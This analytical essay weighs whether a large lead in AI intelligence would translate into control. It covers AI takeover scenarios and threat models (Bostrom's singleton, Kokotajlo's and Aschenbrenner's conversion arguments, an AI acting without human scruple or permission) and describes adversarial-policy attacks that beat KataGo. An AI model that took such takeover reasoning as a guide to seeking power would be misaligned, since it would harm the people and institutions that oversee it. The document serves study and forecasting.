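# Evidence on whether a superintelligent advantage would bring control

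## What it means to turn a lead in intelligence into control

Suppose one actor could reason, plan and invent far better than everyone else. The actor might be a government or a company with an AI system that no rival could match, or the AI system itself. Would everyone else end up doing what this actor wanted, or would it fail, as rich and well-armed states often have against opponents with a fraction of their means? Writers on AI and writers on international security have given opposite answers. The disagreement matters because a government that believes the leader in AI will rule has a reason to race for the lead, and its rivals have a reason to strike before it gets there.

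A *superintelligent advantage* is a very large lead over all rivals in reasoning, planning and invention, whatever that lead achieves. Nobody has ever held one, so any evidence about its effects has to be indirect. *Control* means getting others to do or accept what they would otherwise refuse, on stated matters and for a stated time. *Conversion* is the step from having the advantage to having control. The *conversion view* is that a large enough lead in intelligence would bring control. The *resistance view* is that opponents, physical limits and politics would stop even a very large lead from bringing control.

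### Baldwin's paradox

Political scientists studied this general problem long before people worried about AI. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), David Baldwin observed that predictions based on who has the most resources fail very often, and suggested calling this "the paradox of unrealized power". In his examples from the 1970s, the United States lost to a guerrilla army in Vietnam, Arab states defied Washington without being punished, and tiny Israel had a great deal of influence over American foreign policy.

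Baldwin defines power as any case in which A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He treats it as a kind of cause, and he insists that a claim of power must state or imply its scope (what B is to do) and its domain (who B is). Without these, a list of resources predicts very little. He writes that if someone asks whether an architect has enough material, the sensible reply is to ask whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

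One explanation for why strong actors fail is that they had the resources they needed but lacked the skill or the will to use them. The other is that their resources were the wrong kind for the task, or, as Baldwin puts it, "he had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack and still be useless for rescuing the *Pueblo*, the US Navy ship that North Korea seized in 1968. On the second explanation, the failure is not a paradox, because the forecaster was wrong to assume that whatever works in one contest works in the next.

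Baldwin leans towards the explanation that resources useful for one purpose may not work for another. The owner of an oil field can easily sell it and buy a factory, but political resources have no equivalent of money. A state that can deter atomic attack will have trouble using that ability to gain the leadership of the Third World. Some resources even do harm in the wrong setting. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose.

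Superior intelligence would surely remove lack of skill, or most of it, as a cause of failure, because a superintelligent advantage is a lead in the abilities needed to use an advantage well. Lack of will is harder to remove. A government that refuses to accept heavy casualties, or to kill civilians in large numbers, does not stop refusing because its advisers have become more intelligent. An AI system acting on its own account might have no such scruple, which is one way it could differ from a human government.

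Most of the disagreement is about the wrong-game problem. Intelligence does not change a bridge hand into a poker hand, but it might let its holder choose another game or make new cards. Baldwin allows that some political resources are more flexible than others, and he ranks information and time among the flexible ones. Intelligence presumably belongs near them. Those who believe intelligence can be converted into control need a stronger claim, that it can produce most of the other resources (weapons, wealth, arguments, allies) quickly enough for the original shortage to stop mattering. The difficulty is that whether a threat works depends on what the opponent values, a point Baldwin credits to the political scientist Harold Lasswell and the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, and no improvement in the threat will move an opponent who would rather lose everything than give way.

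### A definition that contains its own answer

Much of the AI debate uses the term "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition, which is a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination".

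By definition, an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could dominate the world, so no war, game or experiment could count against that claim. The term is harmless as long as everybody remembers that it names a result. It misleads when someone argues that AI could put one project years ahead, calls that lead a decisive strategic advantage, and concludes that the project could take over. This argument assumes that the lead would be enough to take over, which is what it needs to show.

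To test whether a lead in intelligence would bring control, we need to describe the lead without mentioning what it achieves, for example as years of technology, extra research per month, or a margin on tasks that both sides attempt. We can then ask how much control a lead of that size would bring. The answer will depend on the setting and on who directs the AI. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have given its owner control of the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that all the copies of an AI program could together outproduce humanity without amounting to a strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies.

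Sceptics also risk making their view impossible to disprove. In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose splitting "intelligence" into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The split is useful, but if an AI system did one day gain control, a sceptic could always reply that it must have had power as well as capability, and that intelligence alone had not been enough. Both sides have to say in advance what would count as a lead in intelligence and what would count as control.

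### Winning, compliance and keeping control

The results of a lead also fall into three kinds. An actor can win a contest, such as a game, a battle or a break-in to a computer network. It can get compliance, meaning that people do what it demands. And it can keep control, meaning that people still comply after they have had time to organise, copy its methods or find allies.

The Gulf War of 1991 shows that a one-sided military victory need not bring control of the defeated country. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote after leaving OpenAI, uses the war to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology is worth. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the American-led coalition destroyed that army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq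 had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Iraq left Kuwait, as the coalition had demanded, but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

An actor might be able to destroy a society that it could not govern. The EA Forum entry suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. But an actor that needs nothing from people has no use for their compliance. Baldwin's strong states wanted things that only their opponents could give, such as a vote, a surrender or a friendly government. Aschenbrenner imagines a leader whose robots do the work, fight the wars and police the streets. If that became possible, much of what political scientists know about why the strong fail to get their way would apply less well, because the strong would no longer need anything that the weak could refuse to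 give.

### The case for conversion

Bostrom's argument, as Grace summarises it, depends on the size of the gap between the leading project and the next. Leading projects of the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead. If AI systems go very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a project that starts slightly late may still be far inferior when the leader's system becomes superintelligent. Bostrom adds that an AI system with such an advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to set up a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

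Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead could bring control without a sudden jump. He grants that progress may be gradual and spread over many projects, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He compares states using the Elo rating from chess, in which a 400-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 90% of the time. He claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead would have been enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in a world moving 10 to 100 times as fast.

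Kokotajlo argues that one project could get that far ahead by hoarding its discoveries, even if all the others together invent more. In his toy model, each project can draw on everything that anyone has published, plus its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but whole economies leak more than AI projects do. He thinks it would be harder to get the other projects to pool their research against the leader than to arrange an embargo, because AI research depends on rare individuals talking face to face. He estimates a 30% or greater chance that a single project will have the ability to take over.

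Kokotajlo's argument is ingenious but fragile. No state has ever fought the world of thirty years earlier, and the thought experiment's comparisons (ships against ships, fighter planes against fighter planes) are about winning contests. His evidence that winning would lead to ruling is mainly the record of colonialism. His closing scenario also assumes faster progress than he began with. In it, a six-month lead is worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which implies a pace 30 to 300 times that of the industrial era. At his initial 10 to 100 times, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range falls short of his own 30-year mark.

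Aschenbrenner goes further, expecting the leader to have billions of automated scientists and engineers and to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, even against a nuclear power. He argues that new sensors would find its submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage its missile launchers, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or what frictions might slow this down.

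Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue others but must still fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear those weapons. They suggest that if only one state had superintelligence, its rivals might be as badly outmatched as the Aztecs were when Cortés arrived. But they expect rivals who see the monopoly coming to sabotage the project first, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres.

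That last point is about whether anybody would obtain the lead, not what the lead would do. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's guide, doubts that a small group could pull ahead, because a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion below the guide, however, he agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise.

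### The case for resistance

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, assumes a lead in intelligence for the sake of argument but doubts that it would bring control. He notes that people learn in war to be unpredictable. They play what game theorists call mixed strategies, varying their choices so that no single counter-move is sure to beat them. Against such opponents, even a perfect intelligence will lose a good part of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 looks like genius in hindsight, but it was a gamble, because the Allied generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had read the plan sooner. Even a superior mind could only have chosen the best gamble available.

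Randomising protects a player only against being out-guessed. Someone who picks at random in rock-paper-scissors is safe from any mind-reader, but a randomiser can still lose nearly every time if the other side has better moves to choose from. The leader in Aschenbrenner's scenario has decades' worth of better moves.

Weisiger's other obstacles are more physical. An army that masses its forces exposes them to overwhelming firepower, and even the least damaging route through a well-prepared defence in depth brings heavy losses. No intelligence can reliably get into an air-gapped computer, which has no connection to the outside. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has led to countermeasures such as jamming and netting, and the side with the better machines still has to replace them as fast as the enemy destroys them. A military AI system may also have blind spots that a motivated enemy will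 look for. But much of this concerns a war between advanced militaries with comparable equipment, and Weisiger expects a widening gap between militaries that have absorbed AI and those that have not.

Weisiger and Aschenbrenner contradict each other on nuclear weapons. Weisiger thinks that hiding the weapons is easier than finding them, that launching them is easier than stopping them, and that one successful attack could be intolerable, so no rational leader would attempt a disarming strike. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would reverse the first two. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, use submarines to illustrate the stakes, without making a forecast. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, each decade would bring a century's worth of progress, while navies plan for submarines to serve for many decades.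 If both sides had faster research, it would presumably also help those who hide submarines.

Politics can also keep a more capable side from gaining control. Weisiger argues that the United States had enough military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not install the governments it wanted, and that no message, however well worded, would persuade soldiers or citizens to abandon their core interests. People who suspected that a message came from an enemy's AI system might resist more strongly. Mateusz argues similarly that being "merely much more powerful" is not enough, and offers an extreme case: the few dozen to few hundred inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, with stone-age tools, have driven off every attempt at contact. This is weak evidence, because the island has little that outsiders want and the easiest ways of subduing it would be monstrous. As Mateusz partly concedes,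 the case shows how moral limits restrain a strong state, which leaves open what a less scrupulous actor could do.

Narayanan and Kapoor, restating *AI as Normal Technology* in September 2025, place the limits earlier, between developing AI and deploying it. They argue that AI does good or harm once people deploy it, and that deployment depends on products, habits, organisations and laws, which change at their own pace. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. An AI system cannot remove these limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made much the same point about armed forces in an interview with Pruet and colleagues, arguing that they cannot benefit from AI they are unable to absorb.

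These are good reasons to expect a leading state to be slow to use its advantage. They apply less clearly to an actor that does not wait for permission. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today, and they say they do not know what comes after it.

### What each side should expect to see

If the conversion view is right, a larger lead in reasoning should overcome a larger material handicap, even when opponents prepare, adapt and join forces. We should also see people yield to a much better persuader or negotiator on matters they care about. Where the strong have failed in the past, the cause should usually be poor decisions or unwillingness to accept the losses that winning required.

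If the resistance view is right, the gains from greater intelligence should level off. Past some point, chance, hidden information or a shortage of resources should limit what a cleverer player can do, and determined opponents should find its blind spots. We should also find that people give way on small things but hold out on large ones, and that strong states have often failed even when they were competent and fully committed. Narayanan and Kapoor have gone further than most by naming two tasks in advance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

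The weight of any such finding depends on how much more likely it is under one view than the other (the *likelihood ratio*), and on how well a result in one setting applies to the real contest (*transfer*). Even the most lopsided victories can be poor evidence by the first standard. Weisiger and Aschenbrenner would have been equally ready to predict the hundred-hour war, since both expect an elite military to crush one that is unprepared for modern battle. They would disagree about what the winner could make the Iraqis do afterwards.

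## How much an observation can show before the event

A war that both views predicted equally strongly gives nobody a reason to switch from one to the other. This follows from Bayes' theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that we should judge a hypothesis by how likely it makes the evidence. To compare two hypotheses, we multiply our old odds by the likelihood ratio to get our new odds.

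Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that someone starts at even odds between the conversion view and the resistance view, and then an AI system wins a contest against human experts. If the win had a probability of 0.9 under the conversion view and 0.7 under the resistance view, the ratio is about 1.3, and belief in the conversion view rises from 50% to about 56%. If the probabilities were instead 0.6 and 0.1, the ratio is 6, and belief rises to about 86%. The win is much better evidence for the conversion view in the second case, even though it was less likely under that view, because it was very unlikely under the resistance view.

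Two writers on AI, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, publicly looked for a prediction on which they would disagree. Yudkowsky expects AI to advance more abruptly than Christiano does. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) reports that Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), and a commenter under Christiano's original post reported that he had confirmed the outcome.

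The result was striking, but the likelihood ratio was only about 2, because both men had thought it unlikely. Christiano had called this "1 bit of epistemic credit" in advance. One commenter thought even doubling trust in Yudkowsky was far too much, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. The two also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time. The question of control has the same difficulty, because the observations that would best distinguish the views may come only with the event itself.

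### Weak systems that fail and strong systems that win easily

Sceptics often point to an AI system that failed at something, and believers point to one that won. Many of these results have likelihood ratios close to 1, meaning they are about equally likely whichever side is right.

Suppose that an AI system no better than a competent diplomat fails to talk a rival government into giving up territory. Failure was likely on both views, since the conversion view is about very large leads. If its probability was 0.98 on the resistance view and 0.95 on the conversion view, the failure would lower belief in the conversion view from 50% to about 49%. A success, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, would have been much more informative, raising that belief to about 71%.

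When a very strong system wins in an easy setting, such as a top chess program beating an amateur, the win also doesn't help settle questions about control, because everyone expected it. If the program kept losing, that would be evidence against the conversion view.

Evidence from a weak system's failure also goes out of date. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that findings about a fast-changing subject can stop being true, which he calls a problem of "temporal validity". He was writing about the internet and politics, but AI systems change even faster. A failure from three years ago may reflect a gap in ability that no longer exists.

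### When the test is not the real thing

So far the example has assumed that the contest was a fair sample of the real struggle for control, but usually it is not. Social scientists call this the problem of external validity. An experiment can be flawless in its own setting and still tell us little about any other. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run political experiments, quotes a standard definition of external validity: "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes".

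A model from the philosophy of science lets us put a number on this. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, ask how much a reading should count when it comes from an instrument that may not work. In their model the instrument is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser. We can treat a game or an experiment in the same way. Let *t* be the probability that the test measures the real thing. If it does not, let *c* be the probability that it gives the same result anyway, whichever view is true. For the result with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, the ratio becomes:

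(0.6*t* + *c*(1 − *t*)) / (0.1*t* + *c*(1 − *t*))

With *t* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.35, the ratio is 0.4125 divided by 0.2875, or about 1.4. Belief in the conversion view reaches only about 59%, compared with 86% if the test certainly measured the real thing. The table keeps *c* at 0.35 and varies *t*.

| Probability that the test measures the real thing (*t*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
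|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 54% |

Doubt about transfer also limits how far any single result can move belief. With *t* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.35, even an outcome certain under the conversion view and impossible under the resistance view would raise belief in the conversion view only to about 66%.

*c* matters almost as much as *t*. Lowering *c* to 0.05 while leaving *t* at 0.25 raises the ratio to 3 and belief to 75%. If an irrelevant test would almost never produce a result, then seeing that result is evidence that the test was relevant. Researchers can therefore learn more from an unrealistic experiment by ruling out ordinary explanations for a win, such as the human players being bored or new to the game.

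Bovens and Hartmann's basic model assumes that the instrument's reliability is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. That assumption is doubtful here. People who hold the conversion view tend to think that a mind able to win at negotiation games would also find some way to win in politics. If they are right, the game is a good test because the conversion view is true. Two people who disagree about *t* may therefore just be disagreeing about the conversion view.

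### Stand-ins for something out of reach

Physicists have a similar problem with black holes. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should give off radiation, but this radiation would be far too faint to detect from Earth. So experimenters built stand-ins, called "dumb holes", in which a fluid flows faster than sound and no sound can escape. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the sonic version of Hawking's effect in an ultra-cold gas. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether such a result supports Hawking's claim about real black holes.

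Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, say that an experiment on a gas can support a model of a black hole. If the two models rest on a common assumption, evidence for the gas model raises our confidence in that assumption, and so in the black hole model. For Hawking radiation, the assumption is that the effect does not depend on the fine-grained physics, which is very different in the two systems. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The experiment can show that anything obeying the equations will radiate, but nobody has been able to check that black holes obey them.

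Crowther and colleagues are right that the value of *t* cannot come from the test itself. We cannot learn whether wargames resemble war by running a thousand of them. But this does not make *t* zero. Someone who is unsure about the resemblance should still adjust their beliefs a little in response to the results, by the amount the formula gives.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, treat these experiments as ordinary arguments from "material analogy", in which two systems share some actual properties. Evidence about control is sometimes stronger in this respect than evidence about black holes, because the people in a persuasion experiment are human, like the people an AI system would have to persuade. But nobody has equations for conquest that could show which differences to ignore, and this makes the evidence about control weaker.

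In more conventional experiments, scientists try to match the conditions that matter. Dardashti and colleagues give the example of researchers who wanted to know how well iron conducts heat in the Earth's core. They squeezed iron samples between diamonds and heated them with a laser until they reached the pressure and temperature of a planet's core. A test of whether a superintelligent advantage would bring control also needs to match the conditions that matter.

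### Why more tests may not help much

Repeating a test tells us more about that test but doesn't reduce the doubt about whether its results transfer. Using different tests is better. If two tests each have a ratio of 1.4 and their weaknesses are unrelated, we can multiply the ratios, which raises belief from 50% to about 66%. We cannot multiply them if the tests share a weakness, such as participants having nothing important to lose. In a model by Dardashti and colleagues, support for Hawking's claim approaches a limit short of certainty however many kinds of dumb hole physicists build, because the evidence from every kind depends on the same assumption.

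A second success can lower our confidence in the view that the first one supported. Bovens and Hartmann show that this happens when an instrument is probably unreliable and, if unreliable, usually gives positive readings. Suppose an AI system wins two different campaigns in the same simulated country, and there is a 25% chance that the simulation is realistic. If it is realistic, each win has a probability of 30% on the conversion view and 10% on the resistance view. If it is unrealistic, the AI system wins 80% of the time on either view. The first win raises belief in the conversion view from 50% to about 52%. The second lowers it to about 51%, because the most likely explanation for two wins is that the simulation is too easy.

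### Which past cases to count

How often much stronger actors got their way in history depends on which cases we count, though such a base rate seems more solid than evidence from experiments. Similarly, an insurer estimating how likely a driver is to crash can look at drivers of the same age, in the same town or with the same make of car. The driver belongs to all these groups, and each has a different accident rate. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

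A contest with a superintelligent actor could be classed with wars between unequal states, first contacts between distant peoples, or the spread of humans at the expense of other apes. Someone could get a high base rate by counting colonial conquests or a low one by counting guerrilla wars. Even the Gulf War alone can count as a success, because it drove an army out of occupied land, or as a failure, because it did not overthrow the ruler. So we need to specify Baldwin's scope and domain before counting cases.

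Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. Statistical adjustment cannot solve this problem if the feature we care about never varied. Humans made the strategy on both sides of every recorded war, so the record contains no case of the intelligence gap we want to know about. To draw conclusions about a superintelligent advantage from these wars, we need a theory of why the strong win or fail, which counting wins and losses alone does not supply.

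### Five questions to ask of each case

The answers to these questions affect how far apart the two views' predictions were, how well the result transfers, or both.

1. *How large was the gap, and in what?* A small lead tests neither view, because both allow that a slightly cleverer actor often fails. We also need to separate a lead in intelligence from a lead in weapons, numbers or money. Where possible, the measure should come from something other than the contest itself, or we will end up calling the winner more intelligent because it won.

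2. *Did rules fix the moves and the goals?* A chess player cannot bribe the other side's bishop or refuse to accept checkmate. Fixed rules take away the stronger mind's chance to invent a new kind of move, and they also take away the weaker side's chance to walk out, hide or change what it is fighting for. A result under fixed rules could therefore mislead us in either direction.

3. *Did opponents know what they faced, adapt to it and combine against it?* A win over isolated opponents who were taken by surprise tells us about the first encounter, and little about whether control would last. But a real superintelligent actor might also strike by surprise, so a test that gives opponents unlimited warning can be unrealistic too.

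4. *Was compliance costly to those who gave it?* Someone who ticks a different box on a survey has given up almost nothing. Experimenters usually measure cheap concessions because they cannot ethically ask people to hand over their savings or betray their country. Both views expect people to give way on small matters, so the evidence becomes useful only as the price of giving way rises.

5. *Did anyone choose the cases by their outcome?* Suppose that 100 expeditions set out to conquer a foreign kingdom, ten succeed, and historians write books about those ten. A reader of the books will find a success rate of 100% whichever view is true, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Lists of famous conquests have this fault, and so does a list of superpowers humiliated by guerrillas. The remedy is to count every attempt, including those that ended too early for anyone to remember them.

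## Chess with missing pieces and beatable Go programs

Board games let us measure a lead in skill in even games, then use handicap games to test how large a disadvantage in other resources it can overcome. Programs passed the best human players years ago, with Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Later results seem to conflict on how much such a lead achieves. A chess program can beat grandmasters after starting without a rook, but the strongest publicly available Go program has lost repeatedly to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

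### Chess at odds

In chess *at odds*, the stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing. By the textbook values (1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for the queen), a full set of pieces is worth 39 points, so a knight is about 8% of the total and a queen about 23%.

Leela Chess Zero is a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. Like other engines, it normally chooses moves by assuming the opponent will find the best reply. This works badly for a player who starts without a queen, because the imagined opponent avoids every trap. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested Leela without its queen against a fixed opponent. Leela won 35% of its games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. Joshi then changed the search so that Leela kept refining its own moves but fixed the imagined opponent's choices,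 including mistakes, after a brief search. With that change, Leela won 82% at 20,000 positions.

Leela's developers had already begun to prepare it for opponents who make mistakes. They started with a "contempt" setting, which makes the program treat its opponent as the weaker player, and later trained separate networks for particular handicaps, according to the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. They trained these networks against a bot that simulated a human grandmaster at small odds or a master at queen odds, according to another thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

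Two matches at knight odds show how much training on human mistakes mattered, since Leela was already far better than any human at ordinary chess before either match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster David Navara beat the first version in March 2024, with six wins, two losses and two draws. Over the next nine months, the developers added training on how humans go wrong. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, played the version with a specialised network and managed one win, six losses and seven draws.

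### How many pieces skill can replace

The table lists results by handicap and by how much time the human had to think. The results come from the same announcement, the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and two later posts by the Leela Chess Zero project, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela starts without | Human opponents | Time for the human | Result for Leela |
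|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Navara, March 2024 | 3 min + 2 s a move | 1 win, 1 draw, 4 losses |
| Knight | Liang, December 2024 | 3 min + 2 s | 6 wins, 4 draws, 0 losses |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
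| Queen (human without a knight) | Felix Xie, international master, March 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 32 points to 25 |
| Queen (human without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster, March 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 14 points to 20 |

Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, was the only titled player to finish ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, and he had a losing record on his first day.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in a slow game, a human rated about 2600, a strong grandmaster, would break even against Leela starting without a knight, and a human rated about 2400 would break even against Leela starting without a rook. It also estimates that removing a rook instead of a knight at the start adds about one pawn to the handicap. So in this range, each extra pawn of handicap lowers Leela's effective rating by roughly 200 points.

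Leela does much worse in slower games. At rook odds, it performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games, a drop of about 600 points, or the equivalent of three pawns. Liang likewise won none of his ten blitz games against Leela, but won one and drew three of the four slower games. Leela plays at blitz speed whatever the time limit, so a slower game gives only the human more time to think. A real opponent with superior intelligence would presumably use the extra time too. Benjamin won his first two games and none afterwards. After the first day, the developers increased the number of positions Leela examined. According to a later post in the thread on his match, this change led to better results, including a score of 8.5 out of 9 in blitz against Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's strongest players.

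With larger handicaps, much weaker players can beat the program. Without its two knights, Leela performed at a rating of only 1743 in Jerusalem, although that figure rests on five games, three of them against fast-improving juniors. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post that charts results at many handicaps, had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess and describes beating Leela on the ninth attempt when it lacked both bishops and both knights, 31% of its material. The commenter argues that superior search needs many possible moves to search through, and a side with a queen and two rooks has few.

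Humans who are ahead can simplify the board by trading equal pieces. This helps them because, as a contributor to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) points out, the side that is behind is better off outnumbered nine to eight than five to four. The five human wins at rook odds in Jerusalem came from simplifying this way, but it took precise play. Nobody won with a move accuracy below 97%, as scored by another engine, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

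### A weak player that beats the strongest program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker practised against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and working up to the strongest. It could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings.

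The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. Its training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule, and they trained a second attacker after the first lost all of its next 1,000 games.

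The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays far better than the best humans, the attacker won 97% of games. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72%. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

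The attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. KataGo's developer wrote in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that people first noticed the weakness with ring-shaped groups in about 2020 or 2021. But Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before they trained a program to look for flaws.

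### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to the program's training, and the original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that fix and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each.

A new attacker using a bigger ring won 56% of games against the repaired KataGo of May 2024, which examined 65,536 positions per move. For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat the defender. The last attacker won 42% of games when the defender examined the same number of positions per move. For the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, in case the old design had caused the blind spot. The resulting program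 played at about the level of top professionals but lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

These defences did make attacks harder. One late attacker won 81% of games when the nine-round defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against new ones. But KataGo trained on a great many examples of the ring trick and still lost to the next variation, whereas a human novice can learn to avoid the trick from a brief explanation.

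### A handicap match at Go in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have counted a single win as a success and that some analysts thought he might need six stones. He won without the ring trick. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he had studied KataGo for months, and that in the second game he steered play into a memorised sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. The humans who beat Leela also won by simplifying the game.

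The time limits also favoured Shin. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and did not calculate during his turns. He still lost the first game after his chance of winning had passed 99%, according to *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (International Business Times). Shin said afterwards that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind. If he is right, KataGo has the same fault as ordinary Leela at queen odds, and a Go program trained on human mistakes might have beaten him.

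### From the board to a struggle for control

The chess and Go results conflict less than they seem to. Leela's developers trained it against imitations of humans, and Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a copy of KataGo. In both cases the winner won by playing moves that a perfect opponent would have punished but the actual opponent did not. So it matters which side in a real contest would know the other's mistakes better. A superintelligent actor would have an enormous written record of human behaviour to learn from. Its opponents might have a copy of it to practise on, or might never have encountered anything like it.

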